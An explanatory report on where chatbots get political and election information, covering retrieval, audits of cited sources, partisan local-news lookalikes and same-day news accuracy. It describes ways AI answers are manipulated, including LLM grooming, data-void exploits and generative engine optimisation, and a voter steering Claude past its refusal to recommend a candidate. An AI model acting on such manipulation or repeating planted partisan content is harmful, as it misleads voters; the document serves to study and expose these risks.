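# Where chatbots get their political answers, and how those answers can be skewed or manipulated

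## How a chatbot finds an answer to a political question

A chatbot is a program that replies to typed questions in ordinary prose. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous body of text and writes its reply a few characters at a time. People now ask chatbots questions they used to type into a search engine, such as who is running for an office, what a ballot measure would do or whether a claim in an advertisement is true. Instead of a list of links to choose from, they get a finished answer whose contents software has already selected. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, work the same way.

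A chatbot's answer to a political question depends on which text reached the model. The model learned from some of that text in training, and the system fetches some from the web after the user asks. Grok can also search posts on a social media platform directly.

### How many people ask

Polls give quite different figures for how many Americans use AI for election information or plan to. In late September 2026, 21% of US adults told AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, that they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) put the share who had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for at only 10%. In mid-October, a Pew Research Center survey found that 8% of adults were using chatbots to find information about the 2026 elections (Van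 Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). In May, 15% of registered voters told the pollster Change Research that they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates (*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026).

Much of the difference between these figures comes from the questions. AP-NORC counted people who planned to use AI as well as those who already had, and it asked about AI in general, which respondents could take to include Google's summaries. Pew counted people who said they were already using chatbots. Change Research asked for a forecast six months ahead. It also recruited respondents through online advertisements and text messages, while Pew and AP-NORC used panels of randomly selected adults. The figures also depend on who is included in the percentage. The local news site Fingerlakes1.com, in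 *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), cited 15% from Pew's detailed results, which is the share among people who use chatbots at all. This matches the Change Research number by coincidence, since the two figures describe different groups.

In one British survey, the share of people who reported using chatbots for political information varied with the wording of the question. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 eligible voters, conducted for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in the four days after the general election of 4 July 2024. Of those who used chatbots, 32% said they had used them to research current affairs or political issues, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters. When the same people were asked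 where they had got political information over the previous four weeks, 9% named chatbots.

Election questions are also a small part of political use. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people used chatbots for matters involving state services, taxes, courts and wars, and that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of their political messages. Someone who uses ChatGPT to draft a letter to a tax office may well tell a pollster that they never use it for politics. Many people also see AI answers without looking for them. In the Change Research poll, 62% expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, though none of these polls measured how many of those searches produced an AI Overview.

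### Training, retrieval and direct access to posts

During training, a developer runs a very large collection of text through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts that text well. The trained model contains these numbers but no stored pages to look things up in. The numbers hold a lot of information about a senator with twenty years of press coverage, but may hold none about a first-time candidate for a state legislature.

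A model's training text ends at a date called the training cutoff, so it does not cover any nomination, debate or withdrawal after that. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) point out in *Inside AI's election news diet* that training stops well before polling day in the US midterms, so the names on the ballot, the latest polls and last week's events have to come from web pages. Without those pages, a model can give a fluent answer that is out of date.

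In retrieval, a system searches the web or another data source and gives the model the text it finds along with the user's question. The model uses both to write its reply. A page published this morning can therefore shape an answer this afternoon without any retraining or change to the model's internal numbers, and it can stop doing so tomorrow if the search engine ranks it lower.

Grok can also draw on X, formerly Twitter. According to xAI's *X Search*, the model can search posts by keyword or meaning, look up users and fetch whole threads. It can therefore find new posts without waiting for a search engine to index them. These posts are user-generated content, meaning text that members of the public can post or edit. Other chatbots also retrieve such content when Reddit threads or Wikipedia articles appear in their search results.

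### Retrieval step by step

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the fullest view of the process in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*. They collected 171,264 conversations, with search logs, donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. They also gave the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company. The prompts came from everyday use of all kinds, and only some were about politics. The models date from the first half of 2026, so the exact figures have probably changed since.

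In an invented example, a voter in the town of Millbrook asks a chatbot in late October 2026, "Where does Helen Varga stand on the data centre?" Varga is a first-time candidate for the state senate, and the town has been arguing about the data centre since August.

The model's first output is either an answer or a call to its search tool. For Varga only a search can help, because the training text contains nothing about her, and an answer without one might describe some other Helen Varga or guess from her party. Models differ widely in how often they search. Of the 1,000 shared prompts, Amani and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140, DeepSeek's model on 584, Grok's on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Part of the difference comes from the standing instructions that a company gives its model. When the researchers gave an older OpenAI model, o4-mini, the instructions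 written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478. Giving GPT-5.3-chat the instructions for o4-mini raised its searches only from 140 to 169, so most of the tendency seems to come from the model itself.

Searching does not reliably improve a chatbot's answers. On prompts where GPT-5.3-chat chose to search, its average factuality score was 3.50 out of 5 with search and 2.81 with search switched off. Claude's average was slightly lower with search (3.29) than without it (3.41). Another language model assigned these scores, and its ratings were within one point of human raters' only 67% to 77% of the time, so the difference for Claude is too small to be reliable.

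Next the model writes its search queries, rarely using the user's exact words. It compresses long prompts into short phrases and often sends several queries, with an average of 1.8 per prompt for Claude and 4.6 for Grok. Many of the words in those queries come from earlier in the conversation. If the Millbrook voter has spent ten minutes complaining about electricity bills, the query may well become "Helen Varga data centre electricity bills", and pages about bills will rank higher. Later queries also pick up words from the first results, so a slanted page in those results can influence the rest of the search.

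The model's search habits matter as much as the user's habits. Miyazaki and Thompson asked five models the same question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for the 18 days before the midterms. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in 6%, while GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and searched mainly for positions. Two voters who asked different models the same question could therefore get an answer about who was ahead or one about policy, because the models had searched for different things before opening any page.

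Users can also deliberately steer a chatbot's searches toward sources that share their views. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who photographs her ballot and asks Claude whom to vote for. Claude declines, as it was trained to do. She then asks for strategic options and for links to well-regarded progressive groups, whose politics she shares, and gets a recommendation for mayor.

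The search engine behind the chatbot then returns a short, ranked list of links. In the donated conversations, each query returned about 14 links for ChatGPT, nine for Claude and Grok, and five for DeepSeek. Ten domains supplied 32% of Grok's search results and 21% of ChatGPT's. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for both chatbots but did not appear in Claude's. Amani and colleagues doubt that users know about these preferences, and users would struggle to find out because the companies do not publish how they rank pages.

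The list for Varga contains only her campaign site, the county election office, a report in the local newspaper and a partisan local-news lookalike (a site that presents itself as a local newspaper but that a political network runs or funds). This is close to what researchers call a data void, a question or search term with little or no reliable material online. With so few pages available, one page can make up much of what the model reads.

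In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) adopt Golebiewski and boyd's earlier list of ways such gaps arise or can be created. Breaking news creates a gap because people search before reporters have established the facts. After the shooting at Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, false claims blaming left-wing groups appeared online before official information, and searches for the town's name returned them. A campaign can also coin a phrase, publish many pages about it and encourage people to search for it. Gaps also form around old terms that serious writers no longer use and loaded questions that reputable sites never address in those words. Sometimes two phrasings of one subject lead to separate sets of pages, as "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" did in 2018. If only fringe blogs come up, a reader can see that on a results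 page but not in a chatbot's confident paragraph.

LLM grooming is the practice of publishing large amounts of text so that language models will repeat it. It can target the models' training data, the pages they retrieve when answering a question, or both. Researchers dispute how much of the propaganda in chatbot answers is due to grooming rather than to a shortage of better pages.

The model picks which pages on the list to read and keep. A page's form can affect that choice as well as its content, and a trade called generative engine optimisation, or GEO, has grown up around this possibility. GEO means writing or placing web content so that AI systems will use and cite it. Guerra and colleagues list tactics from the literature, such as a summary at the top, concrete statistics and inline references. They cite an experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues in which adding references to a page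 in fifth place raised its presence in answers by 115% in the best case. Google tells website owners that many such "hacks" are ineffective and that they needn't rewrite pages for AI, but it has an obvious interest in discouraging these tactics, and its advice covers only its own search. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that some campaign strategists are publishing more material online in formats they expect chatbots to favour, such as bullet points.

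The model then writes its reply from the retrieved text and what it learned in training. Suppose Varga's site says she would back the data centre if the operator paid for power grid upgrades, and the lookalike site says she opposed it until September. The voter may read: "Varga supports the data centre if its operator pays for grid upgrades, a change from her earlier opposition." That sentence combines two sources of very different quality. Some claims have no source in the search results. Amani and colleagues could not match 15% to 20% of claims, or more, to any page the search had returned. In ChatGPT's answers, those claims scored lowest for factuality, at 2.84, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent link supported.

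The final step is citation, when the chatbot chooses which links to show with its answer. ChatGPT linked to 13% of the results its searches returned, DeepSeek to 34% and Grok to under 2%. On average, all four chatbots linked to more popular domains than those in their search results. The paper attributes this to a preference for authoritative sources, but the Tranco ranking it uses measures popularity. The links a user sees can therefore look more mainstream than the full set of pages the search returned.

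### How AI Overviews differ

People choose to open a chatbot, whereas an AI Overview may appear during an ordinary Google search. In an earlier version of its documentation, from 2025, Google said that it shows an overview only when its systems determine that one would add something to the normal results, and that often none appears. Someone who searches for "Helen Varga data centre" may get a summary or just the links.

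Chatbots also differ in which pages they draw on. Google's AI Overviews use the index and ranking systems of Google Search, so a page that ranks well in ordinary search has an advantage. The system runs several related searches at once, which Google calls "query fan-out", and writes its summary from the results. A page is eligible only if Google has indexed it and is allowed to show an extract from it, and if the site's settings include it in the AI features. The usual search links appear below the summary, so readers can compare the two. AI Mode, Google's conversational search, may use different models and show different links for the same question, so a finding about one product may not hold for the other.

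### Blocked crawlers and paywalls

A search engine can return only what its crawlers, the programs that fetch pages automatically, have been able to read. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask specific crawlers not to fetch certain pages, but compliance is voluntary.

OpenAI's GPTBot crawler collects text for training, OAI-SearchBot builds the index for ChatGPT's search, and ChatGPT-User visits a page when a user's question requires it. A newspaper can therefore block GPTBot to keep its articles out of training and still appear in search answers. If it blocks OAI-SearchBot, its reporting disappears from those answers, though a navigational link may remain. OpenAI says that robots.txt rules may not apply to live visits by ChatGPT-User, a policy change that PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* dates to 9 December 2025.

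Reputable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that grades outlets for accuracy. Among sites with a working robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones fully barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so was 23% in September 2023. This gap affects what AI companies may collect, but it does not translate directly into chatbots' answers. A site counts as blocking if it bars any one of 63 crawlers, many of which have nothing to do with live search, and a licensing deal can give an AI company access to content that robots.txt blocks.

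Paywalls limit chatbots' use of news sites in some cases but not others. A crawler without a subscription may get only a headline and two sentences, which makes a free site's rewritten version of the story easier to use. But in the Miyazaki and Thompson study, the news outlet Grok drew on most was the New York Times, which charges its readers.

In Millbrook, the local paper reported on an August debate in which Varga offered the same conditional support she offers now. The paper blocks search crawlers and charges for access. Its headline still appears in the list, but the model cannot read the article, so the lookalike's story that she changed her mind goes uncorrected. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the New York Times that current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to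 find. Coverage in a newspaper that blocks crawlers would help a candidate less.

### Used, cited, listed or absent

Guerra and colleagues sort retrieved pages by whether their content and link appear in the answer. A page is *cited* if both appear together, *used* if only the content appears, *listed* if only the link appears, and *absent* if neither does. In the Millbrook answer, Varga's campaign site is cited. The lookalike is used, since the answer includes its claim about her earlier opposition without linking to it. The county election office is listed, since a link to it appears at the foot of the answer without any of its content. The newspaper is absent.

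Audits are studies in which researchers put a fixed set of questions to a deployed system and code the answers. In most audits, the researchers can see only the links, so if they counted them they would credit the election office and miss the lookalike altogether. Across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, Amani and colleagues found that between 14% and 53% of claims were supported by a page that the search returned but the answer didn't link to. Their method shows that a page supports a claim, but not that the model used the page, because it could have learned the same fact in training.

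Search logs, where researchers can get them, also have gaps. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. Google's Gemini models gave no clickable source in 92% of their answers. The Sonar models of Perplexity, an AI search company, logged a median of ten relevant pages per answer and left a median of five uncredited. OpenAI's GPT-4o cited almost every page in its logs, but the researchers suspect that OpenAI trims the logs to the pages that the answer links to. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations did not appear in its logs at all. These models and percentages are long out of date, but incomplete logs remain a problem for anyone who has to rely on what a company discloses.

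Answers based on training data leave even less evidence to inspect. If a model's description of a political party comes from articles it was trained on two years earlier, the answer may not link to any of them, and no search log will record them.

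## Which sources chatbots cite about elections

Miyazaki and Thompson's Senate study includes one of the largest counts of the sources chatbots cite about elections. Between 17 October and 3 November 2026, they collected more than 15,750 answers about the 35 races from their five models, or about five answers for each model, race and day. They asked one simple question, which didn't specify whether a voter needed polling-place details, the candidates' positions or the latest polls, leaving that choice to each model.

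The models' sources differed as much as their searches did. About a quarter of GPT's citations led to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth led to the candidates' own campaign sites. Over half of Claude's citations led to news sites. Claude also often cited Wikipedia and polls, but almost never a campaign or government site. These differences fit the two models' search habits, since GPT tended to search for candidates' positions, which campaign sites set out, and Claude tended to search for polls, which news sites report. Grok's searches covered a mix of topics, including the candidates, the issues and how to vote.

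Neither mix is clearly better for a voter. A campaign site accurately states its candidate's current promises but leaves out the votes and reversals that a reporter or an opponent would bring up. Someone who reads only poll stories may learn little beyond who is ahead.

Each model also used one news outlet more than any other: AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok. Yahoo mostly republishes other outlets' reporting, including AP's, so a link to Yahoo doesn't show who wrote the story. Claude and GPT may therefore share more of their news than a list of web domains suggests.

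Most pairs of models had less than 10% of their sources in common when they answered the same question on the same day. Part of the difference is ordinary variation, because a model often returns different links when asked the same question twice. Republished stories also add to it, since one AP article at two addresses counts as two sources. Even so, the overlap is low enough that an audit of one chatbot is a poor guide to the others. It also means that getting one page into one set of search results would not be enough to influence every chatbot's answer about a Senate race.

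Some of the models cited Kalshi more often than any site that averages polls. Kalshi is a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays a dollar if a candidate wins and trades at 75 cents implies a 75% chance of victory. Readers can easily mistake that number for a vote share and expect a landslide, when a contract on a candidate with 52% support in the polls could reasonably trade at 75 cents. Kalshi has a commercial interest in being treated as a news source. Free Systems' *Prediction markets are eating American Politics* quotes Kalshi co-founder Tarek Mansour presenting the company's forecasts as a complement to news and polls and as an answer to misinformation.

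### Questions about how to vote

Questions about voting procedure have official answers, and chatbots cite official sites much more often when they answer them, though still not consistently. *AI and Elections*, by States United, an American non-profit that works on election administration, covers common questions on registration, primary dates, voting by mail, polling places, the counting of results and who is running. States United collected 497 answers across six states in a preliminary round in September and October 2025, and 402 in the main round in January and February 2026, nearly all about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. The researchers used the free version of ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews.

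The researchers cared most about whether an answer sent the voter to the state's official election website. ChatGPT mentioned such a site in 39.4% of its answers, and Google's written summaries did so in 55.6%. When asked for the nearest polling place, ChatGPT mentioned a state site 88.2% of the time, compared with 33.6% for all other questions. According to States United, this is because no chatbot can match an unknown address to a precinct map, so it has to send the user to the state's lookup tool. A chatbot can write a plausible answer about registration or mail voting by itself, and it often leaves out the referral.

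Questions about candidates produced the weakest sourcing. ChatGPT averaged 5.6 Wikipedia links per answer on races for governor and more than six on races for attorney general and secretary of state. In nearly every test condition, answers about candidates had no direct links to state election sites, although state election offices keep the filing records. ChatGPT omitted at least one declared candidate from 88.9% of its answers about governors' races. Much of this came from Arizona, where at least nine candidates had declared and filing was still open.

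States United blames the omissions mainly on AI systems being slow to track new filings. It also considers the use of Wikipedia a problem because anyone can edit it. The link counts don't establish that Wikipedia caused any of the omissions, since a Wikipedia list can be out of date, but a model can also drop names from a complete list.

The answers in the main round contained 3,481 links. Of these, 41.5% went to state and local government sources, 23.6% to non-profits that States United considers trustworthy, and 12.3% to Wikipedia. Another 7.6% went to a category that States United calls mixed and unreliable, which includes Reddit and YouTube. The sources in this category vary widely, since YouTube hosts a secretary of state's instructional video as well as videos from the general public.

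Partway through the test, around 2 February 2026, Google began answering election questions with bare lists of links instead of written summaries, though the summaries came back on some later days. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, while the share of answers mentioning a state election site fell from 55.6% to zero. The share fell to zero because States United looked for a recommendation in the explanatory text, which a list of links doesn't have.

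The change also kept States United from testing whether browsing history affects Google's written answers. The group had set up a Google account with a history of browsing sites sceptical of elections, but all 79 answers from that account came after the change and were lists of links. When the researchers asked Google's AI about the change, it gave reasons that included accuracy and making AI search more profitable, but its answer is weak evidence of Google's motives.

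Official sites did better in a larger test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and online manipulation. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports on six models that ISD tested in mid-June 2026. For each of ten states, the researchers wrote 15 routine questions about voting and five leading questions that contained a disputed claim, such as one about tampering with voting machines. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers.

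The answers to the routine questions contained 9,757 links, and 60% of them led to government sites. About another 25% led to civic non-profits. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the fewest links, 867, and 95% of them were to government sites. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the most, 2,648, and 38% of them were to government sites. Gemini linked more to civic groups and to sites such as Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections.

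GPT-5.5 relied more heavily on official pages than Gemini did, but the two were close in accuracy. ISD rated 89% of GPT-5.5's English answers accurate and complete, and 84% of Gemini's. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%, although more than half of each one's citations were to government sites. Citing any source at all seems to have mattered more. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. ISD suspects that the models produced these answers from their training, without searching.

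News media made up a larger share of citations on the leading questions, at 40%, probably because the claims were old and journalists had already checked them. Meta's Muse Spark also gave 20% of its citations to social media, nearly all of them to Instagram and Facebook, which Meta owns. Gemini cited social media less, but 77% of those citations went to YouTube, which Google owns. These patterns don't prove that either company tuned its model to favour its own platforms, since a company's search tools may cover its own sites better.

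None of the models, including Grok, linked to X. ISD reached Grok through an outside service that connects to many companies' models, and Grok may not have had xAI's tool for searching X posts. The result therefore doesn't show what a Grok user on X would see. The other models' answers may also differ somewhat from those in the consumer apps, which can carry instructions and election safeguards that the developer connections lack. The exception is Muse Spark, which ISD tested by hand in Meta's own chatbot.

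In the ISD study, more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations in June went to government sites, but in the Senate study Claude almost never cited one. Model updates between June and October may explain some of the difference, but the questions probably explain most of it. ISD asked things like whether a person can vote by mail in Ohio, and the state publishes the answer. Miyazaki and Thompson asked about a contest between candidates, and election offices only list the candidates' names.

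### Official pages that are out of date or gone

A link to a government site can still lead a voter to the wrong rule. Arizona voters whose mail-ballot signature doesn't match the one on file have a few days after the election to confirm it. State law used to allow five business days in elections that include a federal office, but the legislature changed this to five calendar days for 2024 to 2026. Every model in the ISD test except Gemini gave the old deadline. For the 2026 midterms, the deadline was Sunday 8 November but would have been Tuesday 10 November under the old rule, so a voter who relied on the chatbot could have been two days late.

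de la Fuente and colleagues think the cause lay mostly in the available pages. In Ohio and North Carolina, the best and worst models were more than 50 percentage points apart in accuracy, which suggests that the right information was there and some models failed to find or use it. In Arizona, the gap was only 23 points and no model got above 70%. The researchers take this as a sign that current information was hard for any of them to find. They advise election officials to look for stale pages, old PDFs and material from past elections that is still live on their sites. ISD's count can't separate these from current pages, because it sorted sources by type of domain, such as .gov or .org, and an obsolete PDF on a state website counts as a government source like any other.

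All six models made the same mistake about Pennsylvania. In at least one of the two languages, each said that a missing or wrong date on the outer envelope could by itself disqualify a mail ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. Years of news reports and official guidance contain the earlier rule.

Other official pages have disappeared. In August 2026 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, published a brief on how chatbots respond to conspiracy theories about elections. Its researchers posed as people sympathetic to the theories and kept pressing when a chatbot disagreed. Every chatbot disputed every theory, but one in three answers contained broken links or misleading citations. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the brief, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that many of the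 broken links pointed to the Department of Justice and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and that a lot of them were broken because the Trump administration had taken the pages down.

The one-in-three figure counts both dead links and live links that didn't support the claim, so it doesn't show how often chatbots cited deleted government pages. The dead links probably came from training data or an old search index, since trying to open the pages would have shown that they were gone. The claim next to a dead link may still be correct, but readers can't use the link to check it.

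Norden also raised a problem he said he could not answer. If a once-reliable agency begins to publish false claims about elections, a chatbot that favours government domains may keep citing it. Citation counts would not show the change, since the links would still go to the same government addresses.

### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

de la Fuente and colleagues found that no model had a tendency to cite partisan sources. In September 2026, NewsGuard reported that seven chatbots had cited partisan local-news lookalikes in nearly half of their answers. The two results are compatible, because NewsGuard chose its questions in a very different way.

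NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, picked 12 lookalike sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, and wrote questions about candidates and issues they had recently covered. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the results from a Politico article by two NewsGuard analysts. The seven chatbots gave 168 answers, or 24 each, and 48.2% cited at least one lookalike. ChatGPT cited them most often, in 70.8% of its answers, followed by Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot (both 54.2%), Claude (50%), Gemini (41.7%), Meta AI (37.5%) and Grok (29.2%).

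NewsGuard based its questions on stories that the lookalikes had published, so every question matched at least one lookalike page. The audit therefore shows that chatbots did badly at keeping such a page out of their answers when one was available, but it doesn't measure how often voters run into these sites. A question about Arizona's signature deadline, or about a candidate the networks had ignored, would rarely bring one up.

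The ranking is also rough, because each chatbot gave only 24 answers. ChatGPT cited a lookalike in 17 answers and Grok in seven, a gap too wide to be luck alone. But Claude did so in 12 answers, Gemini in ten and Meta AI in nine, and a second run could easily put those three in a different order.

The chatbots cited left-leaning lookalikes in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard's analysts point out that the left-leaning sites publish much more often, which may explain the difference without any political bias in the models. This is plausible because a site with more pages gives a search engine more chances to find a match. Testing it would require questions on which both sides had published a similar amount.

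Only one of the 168 answers mentioned that a site it cited was partisan. In 7.7% of answers (about 13), a lookalike was the only source cited in the text, although other links appeared in a list at the end. These answers are the most troubling in the audit, because a reader who checked the source beside the claim would have found only the partisan site.

The names of the sites don't help much either. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives an example from Alaska's Senate race, drawing on reporting by a local newspaper, the Juneau Independent. American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent, and One Nation, an organisation aligned with the Republicans, was behind The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent had to explain that it had no connection to The Alaska Independent. If Alaskans could confuse the two, a language model given a headline and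 a few paragraphs, but no list of who owns each site, has little chance of telling them apart.

NewsGuard sells a browser extension, for $4.95 a month, that shows its reliability ratings next to sources in ChatGPT and Gemini. A finding that chatbots fail to label partisan sites is good for that business. The numbers shouldn't be dismissed because of this, but the conflict of interest is a reason to look for similar results from someone without a product to sell.

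A month later, a reporter for NPR, the American public broadcaster, asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th congressional district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published only 16 stories, all about McCann, according to *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026). It was one of ten sites that each promoted a single Democrat in a competitive House race, and they belonged to a group of 37 sites that the security firm VisionHeight had identified. NPR could not find out who ran them.

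Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) summarizes NPR's investigation, in which ChatGPT cited the network in 19 test answers, about half of the total. NPR chose races in which it already knew that lookalikes were active, so this figure has the same limit as NewsGuard's. Huo reported that Google's products avoided promoting these sites, even though any search engine could find them on the open web. This suggests that citing them depended at least partly on how a company's search system ranks and filters pages, and not only on the shortage of local news. Google's filtering also has gaps, since Gemini cited lookalikes in ten of its 24 answers to NewsGuard.

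Lookalike sites can get cited more easily in House races and state contests, which are often nearly data voids, than in a close Senate race, where they have to compete with AP and the New York Times for a place in the results. In McCann's House race, 16 stories were enough to get the Kalamazoo Beacon cited.

### What a citation count measures

Most of these audits cover ChatGPT or the GPT models behind it, but their results differ widely. Evertune, which sells companies tools for tracking how AI systems portray them, reported in *What AI Models Are Saying to Voters Ahead of the Midterms* that about 86% of ChatGPT's sources on midterm prompts were "earned" domains, a marketing term for sites that the subject neither owns nor pays for. Most of these were news outlets. The earned share was 41% across all the prompts Evertune ran in July.

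| Audit | Questions | Unit | Result for ChatGPT or GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Rules and deadlines for voting | Links | 95% to government sites |
| Miyazaki and Thompson | One open question about each Senate race | Links | About 25% to government, almost 20% to campaign sites |
| Evertune | The midterm elections | Links | About 86% to earned domains, mainly news |
| States United | Voting procedure and lists of candidates | Answers | 39.4% mentioned a state election site |
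| NewsGuard, quoted by Slashdot | Subjects that 12 lookalikes had covered | Answers | 70.8% cited a lookalike |

Much of the spread comes from differences in the questions. Newspapers write much more about elections than about brands and products, which presumably make up most of Evertune's ordinary prompts. That could explain Evertune's result, though developers may also have steered their models toward trusted sources on elections, as Evertune suggests. The subject affects the mix in other ways too. On foreign policy, four chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35% of their answers, according to a Forum AI study described in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

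The share of answers that cite a lookalike can be much higher than the share of links that lead to one. Suppose a chatbot gives ten links with each answer, which is about what ChatGPT averaged in the States United study, and each link independently has a probability *p* of leading to a lookalike. The chance that an answer contains at least one is then 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which reaches NewsGuard's overall rate of 48.2% when *p* is only about 6.4%. So nearly half of answers could cite a lookalike even if 94% of links went elsewhere. Which figure is more useful depends on whether readers look at the whole list or only the link beside the sentence they care about.

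Totals across several models have a similar weakness, because they give more weight to models that cite more. Gemini supplied 27% of the links in ISD's routine answers and had the lowest share of links to government sites. Government sites made up 60% of the links from all six models, but about 68% with Gemini excluded. Both figures combine several models, so they don't show how often the one chatbot an average voter uses cites government sites.

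Citations are also poor evidence about training, because text that a model learned from in training usually leaves no link in the answer. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude from the scarcity of partisan links that the citation mix shows no evidence of successful manipulation of training data. That is true, but the citation mix would be unlikely to reveal such manipulation even if it had happened.

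Counting citations shows which sources chatbots put in front of voters. If ChatGPT links to the Kalamazoo Beacon, the page got through the search engine's ranking and the model's selection, and a voter can click on it. But a count doesn't show whether the answer would have been different without the page. McCann had an affordability plan, and ChatGPT might have found it on his campaign site and still put him first. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the same question again with the Beacon removed from the search results.

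## Breaking news and social media as sources

Reporters had been covering the races for months by the time researchers ran most of those election audits. An hour after a shooting or an air strike, by contrast, no model's training text contains anything about it, and the web has very little. Sam Stockwell, a senior researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, told The Guardian in May 2026 that people ask chatbots about such events in real time and that the chatbots "rely probably on social media information" because their training data often has nothing on them (*AI platforms reference Nigel Farage more than other leaders*, republished by Sylhet Mirror, 2026).

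Stockwell had seen people turn to chatbots after events such as the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, but only inferred from the gap in the training data that chatbots then rely on social media. Stockwell also said that companies usually keep secret how their models prioritise sources. The article's reporter stated more firmly that models are more likely to cite social media or the open web when asked about breaking events.

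Chatbots have to get facts newer than their training cutoff from outside the model. Those facts could come from the BBC or AP as well as Facebook, so we need separate evidence to show that chatbots use social media in particular. It is also unclear how often people ask about breaking events. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the companies have not shared this data, and that X, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment.

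### A test on same-day news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on news that was mostly less than a day old. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services and had Gemini 3 Flash write 25 questions per service. Each question had five possible answers and asked for a detail such as a figure, a name or a place. All six chatbots answered the same 2,100 questions with web search on. The latest training cutoff among them was January 2025, so none could have learned about the events in training.

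| Chatbot | All six services | US and Canada | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

These are high scores for news that broke hours earlier, though the ranking of the top chatbots means little, especially as Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions. The multiple-choice format also raised the scores. When the researchers tested the chatbots on one day's questions from April 2026, accuracy fell from 86.9% with answer options to about 70% without them. Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 percentage points and GPT-4o mini about 22. Voters don't give a chatbot answers to choose from, so the lower figure is closer to the accuracy they would get.

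Without search, accuracy on the US and Canadian questions dropped by 31 to 46 points. Grok went from less than one wrong answer a day to about 12 out of 25. The models still got 51% to 61% right, far more than the 20% expected from guessing, because many new stories concern people and disputes already covered in the models' training data. These results support the first half of Stockwell's reasoning, since they show that chatbots depend heavily, though not completely, on outside text for new events.

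Most of the errors came from the search stage. Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had found too little relevant material or none, and in another 32.7% it had used a relevant source whose details differed from the BBC's. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source. Some of the search errors are debatable, since the correct answer was always taken from the BBC article. For example, the BBC wrote that the television drama *Dawson's Creek* had averaged about six million viewers. Grok calculated 4.95 million from the season figures on Wikipedia, chose "five million" and was marked wrong.

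Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages. Accuracy in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish was close to that in English, so the chatbots weren't much less accurate in every language other than English. Suzgun and colleagues found that the chatbots often missed the Hindi report and answered from an English page with different details. The BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, for example, while the English sources gave 10% to 12%.

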